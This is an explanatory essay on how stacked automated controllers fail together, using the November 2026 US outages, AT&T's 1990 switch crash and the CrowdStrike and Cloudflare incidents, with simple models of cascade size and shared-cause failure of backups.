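# Recursive technology risk: how automated systems that control other automated systems can fail together

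## What it means for machines to control machines, and how they fail together

On an ordinary day, nobody adjusts the heating in a modern office block by hand. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is colder than a target temperature and off when it is warm enough. A building management system, a computer in the basement, sets that target, lowering it at night and raising it an hour before people arrive. The manufacturer's cloud service monitors thousands of these computers, sends them new software and restarts any that stop responding.

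Every link in this chain is a controller, a device or program that observes something and changes it to keep it in a desired state. The thermostat measures the air and adjusts the boiler. The building system reads the clock and the weather and adjusts the thermostat, and the cloud service monitors the building system and changes its software. The thermostat is therefore both a controller and a machine that another controller operates. The control layer is the set of controllers that manage other machines, as distinct from the machines that do the work, here the boilers, pumps and radiators.

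"Recursive technology" means technology in which automated systems operate other automated systems. It is a descriptive label, not an established term; engineers speak of supervisory control, orchestration or network management, depending on their field. Examples include software that repairs cloud servers, protective devices that disconnect power plants from the grid, and AI agents that direct other agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, rather than only answering.

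Stacking controllers in this way lets a single fault reach further. If each building has 200 thermostats and the cloud service manages 1,000 buildings, a broken thermostat leaves one room cold, but a wrong setting in the cloud service can leave 200,000 rooms cold, even if every boiler works. Repair is also harder if engineers normally restart building systems through the cloud service that has just failed.

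### Coincidence, common cause and cascade

Suppose tenants in ten buildings wake up cold on the same morning. This could have happened in at least three different ways, though it looks like one event from the outside.

If the heating fails in ten buildings at once, it may be a coincidence, with a stuck valve in one building, a blown fuse in another, and unrelated faults in the rest. It may be a common-cause failure, in which many parts fail at once because they share a defect, an input or a supplier. For example, the thermostats in all ten buildings might have clocks that go wrong on the same date. Or it may be a cascade, in which each failed part makes others fail. If the buildings share a heating network and one boiler stops, the other boilers have to work harder. The weakest of them then stops under the strain, which adds to the load on the rest.

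One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened without the connections. Without the pipes between the buildings, the cascade would have ended at the first boiler, but the thermostats with the bad clocks would still have failed, because no thermostat's failure caused another's. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Spare capacity and barriers help against a cascade, varied equipment helps against a common cause, and a coincidence requires ten separate repairs.

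Real failures often mix the types. The extreme case is what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail in the same period and each makes the others' failures worse.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 16 November 2026, several large American systems failed. Microsoft's email and office services went down on Thursday for nearly 24 hours. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. On Monday United Airlines had a systemwide outage for more than 90 minutes, and transactions slowed at JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Series of recent outages, disruptions concerning Georgians* lists a fifth failure, at the payroll software company Workday.

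Many people suspected a common cause. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) reports that Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, told Fox News that cybersecurity officials considered the events unrelated. He then said that an unnamed technologist who had briefed him blamed artificial intelligence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio answered that the government had "zero evidence" of a connection. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, agreed that the events looked connected but thought all the available evidence suggested they were not.

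Denials like these are weak evidence on their own, especially when they come within days. The separate, fairly specific causes that have come out since are better evidence.

The FAA's is the most detailed and the most disputed. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* sets out the preliminary findings that the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress. On 21 October a technician for L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's communications network, tried to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and gave up. A router directs data between parts of a network and exchanges messages with other routers about which paths work, so it is a controller too. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault that kept the router from configuring itself. He "ultimately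 forced it through", in Bedford's words, causing a flood of signalling over a backup copper line that spread across the network. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) relays the FAA's account that instability reached 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft en route.

Who is to blame is still disputed. L3Harris attributes the failure to an incompatibility between two types of router. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Cisco, which made one of the two, disagrees. Its post-mortem found that L3Harris had placed routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, when they belong nearer the centre. The maker of the other router replied that its product performed as L3Harris had configured it. None of these accounts involves Microsoft, a bank or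 an airline's own computers.

Microsoft traced its outage to a defect that had been in its own servers since July. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* explains that the trouble seemed to reach other banks because their customers' transactions slowed when Chase was the other party. The chief of the federal bank regulator called the Chase disruption an "isolated incident", though his agency still plans to investigate, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs*. United gave the least detail, citing only a technical issue unrelated to cybersecurity. That is too little to rule anything out, but nothing links United's problem to the others.

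The outages look like a coincidence, though a rush to fix security flaws may link them. AI tools now find these flaws much faster than people did, and companies hurry to fix them. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year before. Senator Mark Warner argued that this pace strains systems not built for it. By 24 November, US officials were attributing the outages to the push to fix vulnerabilities, according to the headline of ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

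This explanation of the outages is only partly convincing. The FAA's technician was replacing old telephone-era equipment, not patching a security hole. Microsoft's defect arrived in July, before the autumn rush. JPMorgan's trouble followed a software release, which could fit the explanation, depending on what the release was for. Most of the outages did begin during changes to a working system. TechCentral.ie's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* likewise attributes almost all of them to routine maintenance or bugs.

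Still, a general rise in the pace of change could make clusters of outages more likely simply by making outages more frequent, even if no failure spreads from one company to another. Suppose that outages big enough for the national news happen independently, at an average of one a month, and divide the year into five-day blocks. The chance that at least one block contains four or more outages is roughly 1 in 500. If the average is one a week, the chance is about 1 in 3. (This treats the number of outages in a block as a Poisson variable, the usual model for independent events at a steady rate.) The true rate is unknown, since it depends on what counts as big enough, but in this example a little over four times as many outages makes such a cluster nearly 200 times as likely.

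Attention also plays a part, since a 90-minute airline outage might have drawn little notice in a quieter week. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) starts its list of failures on 20 October, with a power problem at a Google data centre in London, and suggests that they may not have come "at once".

### How far a cascade runs

There was probably no cascade between the organisations, then, but there was one inside each of two of them. Microsoft's is better documented, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* gives the sequence. The failure began in the gateway servers, through which users connect. Early on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams, the chat and meeting program, switch automatically to a gateway it shared with Exchange Online, the email service. Nearly 14 per cent of gateway capacity was out of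 service while Microsoft deployed a new version. About 15 hours after the switch, North American demand peaked, and the July defect made some of the servers unresponsive.

Traffic management software then redirected their requests to the servers that still worked, as it was designed to do. The extra requests overloaded those servers, and they failed too. When North America had no capacity left, the software sent the traffic to other regions, which spread the disruption. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the North American servers were unresponsive.

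A simple formula describes how large a cascade gets. Let λ, the branching ratio, be the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. One initial failure causes λ others on average. Those cause λ² between them, the next round brings λ³, and so on. Counting the first failure, the expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ), provided that λ is below 1.

At λ = 0.5 the expected total is 2 failures, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. The total is far more sensitive to λ near 1 than at small values. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. A system can therefore drift towards danger for a long time while its everyday failures look only slightly worse.

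At λ = 1 or above, the sum has no finite value, and the failure can run through the whole system. But if the number of further failures again follows a Poisson distribution, a cascade with λ = 1.5 still dies out by chance about 42 per cent of the time. When λ is below 1, the average is also a poor guide to the size of any one cascade. With λ = 0.9, about 41 per cent of cascades stop at the first failure, and the standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the mean. An operator who has seen twenty small incidents may therefore still know very little about how large the next one will be.

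The formula rests on several assumptions:

- λ is the same at every step of the cascade.
- Each failure causes others independently of what the remaining failures are doing.
- There are always plenty of healthy parts left to fail.
- Nobody repairs anything or intervenes while the cascade runs.

The third assumption makes the formula overestimate large cascades, because a finite system runs out of parts. Overloads break the first assumption and make the formula underestimate. If servers share their work evenly, taking 14 per cent of them out of service raises the load on each of the others by about 16 per cent. Taking out 80 per cent leaves each remaining server with five times its normal load. In a cascade like Microsoft's, λ rises with traffic and rises again as servers fail, so it may be well below 1 at midnight and above 1 at noon. A λ estimated from quiet days would have understated the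 risk on 12 November.

### Why a second copy helps less than it seems to

The usual protection against failure is a backup. If a device and its backup each have a 0.001 probability of failing in a given period, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But the failures of two devices of the same design are seldom independent.

Reliability engineers have a simple correction called the beta-factor model, which came out of nuclear safety work in the 1970s. Say that a device fails with probability p, and that a share β of its failures has a cause that strikes its twin as well, such as a design flaw, a flood or a mistake by the same maintenance crew. The shared cause then takes out both devices with probability βp. Each device also fails for private reasons with probability (1 − β)p, and two private failures coincide with probability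 ((1 − β)p)². The probability that both fail is approximately the sum:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0, this gives the earlier figure of one in a million. With β = 0.1, it gives 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in ten thousand. So if a tenth of failures share a cause, the pair is about a hundred times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent. Even with β = 0.01, it is about eleven times as likely to fail.

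Nearly all of the remaining risk is in the first term, which adding identical devices does not reduce. A third device shrinks only the private part, which was already tiny, so the probability that all three fail stays at about one in ten thousand. Reducing β does lower the risk, and that usually means using a backup with a different design, supplier or power source.

The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always affects every copy, when in practice it may affect only two out of five. Engineers also have to estimate β from failure records, which are sparse for the events that matter most. For hardware, they often assume values between about 1 and 10 per cent. β can be far higher for software, because two copies of the same program, given the same input, will generally make the same mistake. For that kind of fault, β is close to 1 and the second copy gives almost no protection.

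Microsoft's gateways fit this description. The servers shared the July defect, so each server that took over from a failed one was liable to fail in the same way under the same load. In effect, the shared defect set λ. Without it, redirecting traffic would have been harmless. According to Microsoft (2026), the three conditions that triggered the failure (the maintenance, the extra Teams traffic and the daily peak) would not have disrupted the service without the defect, even in combination.

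### Perrow's two conditions

Neither formula accounts well for accidents like that one, because both start from parts that fail. In Microsoft's case, maintenance, a switch to a backup and a busy afternoon were all normal, and the defect had done no visible harm for months, so singling out one of them as the cause explains little.

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote the classic account of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He identified two conditions. First, parts of the system interact in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot readily understand at the time. Second, the parts are tightly coupled, meaning that they are linked so directly that trouble spreads from one to another before anyone can intervene. A loosely coupled system has slack, in the form of time, stock or spare staff, and people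 can improvise.

Perrow argued that systems are dangerous when they combine unexpected interactions with tight coupling. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so a timetable mistake can wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are fairly simple, and engineers can list most of what might go wrong. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, though other researchers dispute this.

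Stacked controllers tend to meet both conditions. Each controller responds to what the others do, including in combinations that no designer tested, and each acts in seconds or less. In the FAA's outage, a fault on one line and a router forced into service in Arkansas destabilized communications across most of the country. People needed hours to find where the outage had started, and The Wall Street Journal reports that an FAA employee helped pinpoint the site. A router upgrade had disrupted the same contractor's network in 2009, and an FAA report on that disruption found that the system for warning engineers about overloaded routers had also failed.

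Coupling is partly a matter of choice, and Microsoft's plans since the outage would loosen it in some ways and tighten it in others. Its engineers are working on load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that servers can handle the rest, and on partitioning traffic so that trouble in one part stays there. Both loosen the coupling. But IBTimes UK also reports that the head of the division wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe deployment worldwide within an hour, after one fix took five to six days. That would leave little time to notice a faulty fix before it reached every server.

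## The AT&T telephone failure of 1990, in which recovering switches crashed their neighbours

A faulty update can also run for weeks before anyone notices. In mid-December 1989 AT&T, which carried about 70 per cent of American long-distance calls, installed new software in its telephone switches. The software ran through the Christmas season without visible trouble. On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, switches across the country began to reset themselves repeatedly, and about half of all calls on the network failed until late that night.

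A long-distance switch was a large computer that received a call from a local exchange and passed it on towards its destination. Kuhn (1997) remarked that connecting one point to another takes some of the most complex computing systems in existence. AT&T had 114 of these switches, all 4ESS models. Each could handle up to 700,000 calls an hour and choose among 14 routes for a call, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995).

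Conversations travelled on one network, and the instructions for connecting them travelled on another, the signalling network. Before connecting a call, a switch exchanged messages with the switch at the far end to check that that switch could take the call. Each switch also kept a status map, a record of which other switches were accepting calls. A special processor linked the switch to the signalling network and maintained this map, with an identical processor as a backup. These processors were part of the control layer and carried no conversations, but a switch that lost both could not set up calls.

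### How one reset caused others

AT&T explained the failure in a technical report, which Kemp (1990), in *AT&T Crash Statement*, posted to an online telephone forum on 28 January. Two days earlier the computer scientist Peter Neumann had passed on a fuller account of the messages between switches. Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, had given it to the trade magazine *Telephony*, and Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, reproduced it. Together they give this sequence:

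1. At about 2:30 p.m. a switch in New York developed a minor hardware fault. Its recovery software stopped new calls for four to six seconds while it reset the equipment. It also notified the neighbouring switches, which marked New York as out of service.
2. New York finished its recovery and started sending calls again. The first call attempt served as the signal that it was back.
3. At a neighbouring switch, the signalling processor received this call attempt and began to update its status map. For the next several seconds, a software flaw left the processor vulnerable.
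4. Two call attempts from New York arrived less than a hundredth of a second apart. The flawed software damaged some of the processor's data, and the processor went out of service to restart.
5. The standby processor took over, received another closely spaced pair and failed in the same way. The neighbouring switch was now cut off from the signalling network.
6. That switch notified its own neighbours that it was out of service, restarted, and began sending calls again. Every switch connected to it was now where the first neighbour had been at step 3.

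The December update had changed the second step. Under the old software, a returning switch sent a message that it was working again, and its neighbour double-checked. The update let the neighbour react sooner by treating calls from the returning switch as the sign that it was working. In Perrow's terms, AT&T had removed a little slack and coupled the switches more tightly.

Accounts of the trigger differ. Burke writes that a routine self-test had found the New York switch close to its load limit, and does not mention a hardware fault. AT&T first said publicly that a program at the New York station had malfunctioned, and Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, quotes a spokesman who could not "categorically" rule out sabotage. A caller also claimed to reporters that he and his friends had broken into the switch. AT&T's later report deserves more weight, because by then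 its engineers had reproduced the failure in a laboratory without an intruder.

### The error in the program

AT&T's report does not show the faulty code, and btw.media points out in a 2026 analysis that the public record does not contain it. The usual explanation goes back at least to an email of 19 January 1990, which Leonard (1990), in *problems/risks due to programming language, stories requested*, quotes from another programmer's post. Burke gives a version in pseudocode. Simplified further, it looks like this:

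```
sort the message by type:
    case "call attempt":
        if the status map lists the sender as out of service:
            if the write buffer is empty:
                list the sender as in service
            else:
                break
        process the message and set pointers to its optional data
        break
work on the optional data, using the pointers
```

The first call attempt from New York finds the buffer empty, so the program updates the map and carries on. If a second attempt arrives before it finishes, the buffer is still in use, and the program reaches the first `break`. The programmer apparently meant `break` to leave only the `if` clause, so that the program would then process the message as usual. But the program is written in C, where `break` leaves the whole block that sorts messages by type. The program therefore skips the line that sets the pointers and goes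 straight to the last line, which uses them anyway. According to Burke, this overwrote important data. Other software in the switch detected the damage and shut the processor down to restart it.

This explanation fits the behaviour that AT&T described, down to the dependence on timing, but it remains a reconstruction.

AT&T reported that it had tested the update rigorously and that nobody could have predicted this combination of events. The combination was narrow, since a neighbour had to be returning from an outage and two of its calls had to arrive almost together during the few seconds of updating. A test of a switch in steady operation would never have run the faulty line of code.

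Stanley Chow worked on a competing switch at Bell-Northern Research. In the RISKS Digest (1990), a forum on computer hazards that Neumann moderated, he asked how AT&T could have released such a simple and reproducible bug. He suggested that systems rarely need error recovery, so most people don't think about it, and that it is even harder to test than to design. In a later issue, Clifford Johnson argued that all programmers make mistakes like the misplaced `break`, and that the real problem was that colleagues and supervisors had missed it in review.

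*APPLICATION NOTE*, a document promoting a testing tool called TCAT, claims that AT&T would have found the error by running every branch of the program at least once. The claim is plausible despite its source, because a test that reached the faulty branch would probably have made the processor restart in front of the testers. AT&T's laboratory could produce the failure once engineers knew what to look for, so it is too generous to say that nobody could have predicted it. Testers did not need to predict the whole sequence, since restarting one switch under heavy simulated traffic and watching its neighbours might have been enough to reveal the problem.

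### Why the cascade lasted and then stopped

Du (2006), in *Identifying Control and Management Plane Poison Message Failure by K-Nearest Neighbor Method*, classes the AT&T failure as a "poison message" failure, in which messages passing between machines make each receiver fail with some probability, even though the messages can be normal. In the AT&T failure, this probability depended on how fast call attempts were arriving. Multiplying this probability by the number of neighbours gives the branching ratio, λ.

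A rough model shows how strongly λ depended on traffic. Suppose that a returning switch sends r calls per second to each neighbour, at random moments, and that the neighbour's processor is vulnerable for W seconds. About rW calls arrive in that time. Each has a chance of about rδ of being followed by another within δ seconds, so the expected number of dangerous pairs is about

rW × rδ = r²δW

AT&T gave δ as 0.01 seconds and W as "several seconds", taken here as 4. At two calls per second, the expected number of dangerous pairs is 0.16, which gives a 15 per cent chance of at least one. A switch crashes only if its standby processor fails too. If the standby has the same, independent chance of failing, both fail about 2.2 per cent of the time. A recovering switch with 100 neighbours would then crash an average of 2.2 of them (λ = 2.2), so the cascade grows.

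At one call per second, the chance that a processor fails drops to about 4 per cent, and the chance that both fail drops to about 0.15 per cent, so λ is only 0.15. Halving the traffic cuts λ by a factor of about 14 because a cut-off requires two pairs of calls, and the chance of each pair depends on the square of the traffic.

These numbers are illustrative, because AT&T's report gives neither the number of links per switch nor the call rates. Two calls per second is high for an average, since Burke's figure of 700,000 calls an hour, spread evenly over 113 neighbours, comes to about 1.7 per second for each. But traffic between big cities was presumably heavier than average, and Burke notes that a recovering switch also released the signals that had piled up while it was out of service.

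The cascade could continue because a switch that had reset itself was back in service within seconds and could fail again. AT&T's report attributes the persistence to "the constant pressure of the traffic load". Callers who got a busy signal and redialled probably added to that pressure, so the failure was also partly a self-sustaining overload.

Engineers first tried their standard procedures for restoring the signalling network, which had always worked before but failed this time. They did not yet understand the mechanism and had to infer it from the messages passing between switches. Suspending signalling traffic on the backup links then worked, because it reduced the message load on the processors. The last link was clear at 11:30 p.m. Burke instead credits the recovery to the natural fall in calls late in the evening. Both would have lowered λ, and the published accounts don't show how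 much each contributed. Once λ is well below 1, the resets die out quickly. At a λ of 0.15, 50 resetting switches cause about 8 further resets, and those cause about 1 more.

The next day AT&T replaced the update with the previous program. Its engineers then found, reproduced and corrected the flaw, tested the fix and restored the backup links.

It is unclear from AT&T's report why the cascade did not start earlier. AT&T described the pause in New York as typical maintenance and the day's traffic as lighter than on a normal Monday, so similar pauses at busier times should already have started it. Perhaps such pauses were rare in those four weeks, or perhaps the calls that followed them happened not to arrive in close pairs.

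### How many calls were lost

According to AT&T figures in Sims's article of 17 January, callers dialled 148 million calls that Monday and 83 million went through, a difference of 65 million. Burke puts the number of blocked calls at over 50 million, close to an estimate by the news agency UPI that btw.media cites. The writer Bruce Sterling gives about 70 million in *CRASHING THE SYSTEM*.

These totals count attempts, so they overstate the number of conversations that never took place. In *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990), a Hilton spokeswoman said she could get through if she was persistent, though it might take ten calls. AT&T called the day's traffic light, but the 83 million completed calls exceed the 80 million that Sims gives for a normal business day, so the published figures can't all be counts of the same thing.

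Sources also differ on the duration. AT&T's times imply nine hours, while *Designing fault tolerant networks to prevent poison message failure* (Du, Shayman and Skoog, 2008) puts the instability at around six hours, with more than half of calls blocked for most of that time. Burke estimates that AT&T lost more than $60 million in unconnected calls, but btw.media found no confirmed figure for the loss.

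### Why the spares did not help

AT&T had plenty of spare equipment. Each switch had a second signalling processor, each call had alternative routes, and the signalling network had backup links, but all of these depended on processors with the same flaw. In the beta-factor model, β for this fault was close to 1. A third identical processor would have lowered the risk only by requiring one more unlucky pair of calls, and heavy traffic kept producing such pairs.

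The flaw was also in the procedure meant to contain failures. Seese explained that a switch with a damaged processor shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem. The shutdown was harmless, but each return to service exposed all the switch's neighbours to the flaw. Du and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary network fault, in which one machine breaks and its neighbours suffer consequences such as congestion. In the AT&T case, the failure itself passed from machine to machine through successful recoveries.

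Equipment with different software did help. MCI and US Sprint, AT&T's main rivals, used the same new switching technology but reported no problems on their long-distance networks. The Pacific Stock Exchange had designed its trading network to switch to another carrier, and its communications manager reported minimal interruption. Ordinary customers could also reach the rival networks by dialling a short access code, but AT&T's operators at first refused to give out the codes.

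Running different software within one network is harder. Du and colleagues report that network providers had studied the idea and judged it too costly and unmanageable. It also would not help against a flaw in a protocol that all the machines must follow. They propose blocking suspect types of message until the failures stop, which is roughly what AT&T's engineers did by hand when they suspended the backup links. In Du's simulations of a 50-router network, a program that compared the pattern of failed machines with earlier examples identified the responsible message type in 26 of 30 cases. The simulations assumed that only one type was responsible. Blocking also disrupts service, since the messages that crashed AT&T's switches also set up its customers' calls.

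## Faulty files sent automatically to whole fleets: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

AT&T's flawed program ran for a month before an unlucky sequence of calls exposed it. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty data file that stopped about 8.5 million Windows computers, most of them soon after it arrived. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file disrupted Cloudflare, whose servers relay traffic between websites and their visitors, for about three hours. Each company had automatically sent its file to a whole fleet of machines without waiting to see how it affected the first few.

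Both outages were mainly common-cause failures, not cascades, because in each case the machines had all automatically received the same faulty file from the same source.

### Why data files travelled faster than program code

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to watch for signs of attack. The company occasionally releases a new version of the sensor, but much more often it sends small data files containing patterns of behaviour to look for. The usual reason for sending such files is that they let a security product adapt quickly to new threats (CrowdStrike, 2024). Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told a House subcommittee that it sends 10 to 12 of these files a day (CRN, *CrowdStrike Exec*).

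According to the *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike put new program versions through automated and manual tests, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The data files skipped most of these steps. CrowdStrike tested each new category of pattern, but then relied on a program called the Content Validator to check individual files before release.

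The values in a data file decide which parts of a program run, so a new file can set off an operation that no test of the program covered. Data nonetheless seems to have been considered safer than code, on the grounds that it only fills in values for a program that engineers have already tested.

Cloudflare made the same distinction. Its plan for preventing further outages, *Code Orange* (2025), explains that new software had to pass several gates, starting with the traffic of the company's own employees. But a configuration change, meaning a change to the settings and data that the software uses, reached 90 per cent of servers within seconds.

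### The twenty-first field

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a category of pattern for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the category's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch went unnoticed for almost five months because the automated tests, and the four sets of patterns that CrowdStrike released in March and April, all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to look up the missing one.

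One of the patterns released on 19 July had a real criterion in that field. The validator approved the pattern because it checked the file against the definition, which allowed 21 fields, and not against the code that would read the file.

The sensor kept its 20 inputs as a list of memory addresses. When Windows next notified it of activity on one of these channels, the sensor read the 21st position, past the end of the list, and treated the contents as an address. The code checked that the position wasn't empty, and it wasn't, but its contents didn't point to valid memory. In Nextgov's *House lawmakers question CrowdStrike exec over July IT outage* (2024), Meyers compares this to moving a chess piece to a square that does not exist.

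Windows stopped the whole computer because part of the CrowdStrike sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where there is no more-trusted layer to contain a fault. If a word processor made this mistake, Windows would close it and everything else would keep running. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) says kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application" and explains why security companies accept this risk. From the kernel, their software can watch the whole system and start before most malicious programs do, and it is harder for an intruder to switch off.

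CrowdStrike's preliminary review gives three reasons for releasing the file without further tests: a stress test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of the four earlier releases. None of them involved looking up the 21st value. Checking that the position was within the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added that check six days later.

### Machines that could not fetch the correction

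CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 1,800 a second. Computers that were switched off or disconnected during those 78 minutes were not affected.

Withdrawing the file did little for computers that had already crashed. The sensor had saved the file on disk, and its driver, which runs in the kernel, loads early each time a computer starts. A crashed computer would therefore restart, read the same file and often crash again before it could download the corrected one. Microsoft's crash data fits this. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage* reports over 4 million crashes on over 2 million machines that day, or about two each, counting only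 customers who share crash reports.

The service that normally repaired the fleet could no longer reach the machines that needed repair. Administrators had to apply the fix to each computer by hand unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the work and released a recovery tool (Microsoft, 2024). By 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, about 99 per cent of the usual number of sensors were online.

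The affected devices were less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports 3,000 cancelled flights, 11,800 delayed flights, cancelled operations and disruption at emergency call centres.

The most widely cited estimate of the losses is *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), from Parametrix, a company that sells insurance against outages. It covers direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix estimated that 125 of them were affected, losing about $43 million each on average. Healthcare companies lost the most, $1.94 billion, and six airlines lost about $860 million in total. Parametrix published the estimate five days after the outage and based it on a model, not company accounts. The estimate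 leaves out smaller businesses, public bodies and most of the world outside the United States, so the full cost was probably higher.

Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 per cent of the $5.4 billion. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

### Cloudflare's good and bad files

Cloudflare's outage began with an automatically generated file. The file listed the features, or traits of a web request, that a machine-learning model used to estimate whether the request came from a human or a bot. There were about 60 of them. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and an automated system then sent it to every server so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot (Cloudflare, 2025).

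At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers began to change the permissions on that database, which was spread over many machines. The change let users see details of underlying tables that had been hidden. The query that built the file retrieved a table's columns without specifying which database the table was in, so once the underlying tables became visible, it returned their columns too and filled the file with duplicates.

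Cloudflare's servers reserve memory in advance for at most 200 features, and the new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare writes that the change more than doubled the number of rows, but if its other figures are right, the number more than tripled, from 60 to over 200.) The limit check correctly returned an error, but the surrounding code did not handle it, so the program stopped and visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

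Then the network recovered, and a little later it failed again. The engineers were changing the permissions gradually, so at first a new file was bad only if the query ran on a part of the database that had already changed. If a quarter of the database had changed, about one file in four would be bad, and that file would go to every server. Once the change had reached the whole database, every new file was bad and the network stayed down.

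Changing the database gradually was a sensible precaution, but it gave no protection because a single altered part could produce a faulty file that went out worldwide. The slow pace also made the symptoms harder to interpret.

Internal errors don't usually come and go like that, so staff suspected an attack. A network of hijacked devices called Aisuru had recently sent a series of very large floods of hostile traffic. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment and had no connection with Cloudflare's systems, also went down at about the same time, but this turned out to be a coincidence.

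Cloudflare's automated tests detected trouble at 11:31, but the team first worked on a storage service where the symptoms had appeared. By 13:37 engineers were confident that the file was the cause. They stopped new files at 14:24 and had an old one running worldwide by 14:30. Cloudflare's post-mortem gives the start as 11:20 in its text and 11:28 in its timeline, while *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the outside observer ThousandEyes, reports failures from about 11:30. Cloudflare's later plan gives the duration as roughly two hours and ten minutes, without explaining the figure.

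The failure made repair harder at Cloudflare, as it had for CrowdStrike's customers. Security systems blocked some engineers from the tools they needed. Customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was also down. After the good file was in place, a backlog of login attempts, enlarged by retries, overwhelmed the control panel until Cloudflare added capacity at about 15:30.

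### The outage of 5 December

Less than three weeks later, 28 per cent of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles failed for about 25 minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. They began gradually releasing a change that let each server hold more data, so that it could check larger requests for signs of an attack.

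An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at that moment, so the engineers switched it off through a system that sent the instruction to every server within seconds. Cloudflare had used the same emergency switch many times, but never on a rule that runs other rules. The server program skipped the rule as instructed, but a mistake that had been in the code for years made it then try to read the rule's results. There were none, so it returned errors.

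Cloudflare was running two versions of its server software during both outages because it was moving customers from one to the other. In November, the new version returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked people. In December, only the old version failed. The beta-factor model's advice to use varied equipment holds up fairly well here, since the two versions never failed in the same way, although in November neither worked correctly.

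After its November outage, Cloudflare promised to release configuration changes more carefully. It believed the new safeguards would have helped in December, but it had not finished putting them in place.

### What a one-hour wait buys

The main safeguard both companies adopted is the staged rollout, which sends a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. Suppose a company manages 8 million computers and releases a file that stops every machine it reaches, and each stopped machine takes 15 minutes to repair by hand. The company could send the file to all of them at once, or to 1 per cent of them and then wait an hour.

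| | All at once | 1 per cent first |
|---|---|---|
| Machines stopped | 8,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Hours of repair work | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Machines that wait an hour for the file | 0 | 7,920,000 |

Staging cuts the damage by a factor of 100, provided that a person or program notices the failures within the hour. A stopped computer sends no error report, so the monitoring has to count silence as a failure.

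The method works best against faults that appear quickly and on most machines, as CrowdStrike's did. It would have done little against AT&T's flaw, which took a month to appear. It also fails if the first machines differ from the rest in a relevant way, such as carrying less traffic. The monitoring must also cover everything that depends on a change, as Cloudflare's gradual database change showed.

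### The argument for speed

Every hour of waiting also leaves most machines without the new protection. The React flaw of December 2025, for example, let an attacker run programs on someone else's server without logging in. React's developers gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to TechInformed. Attackers can start using a flaw like that as soon as they hear about it, so a company may be breached while it tests its defence.

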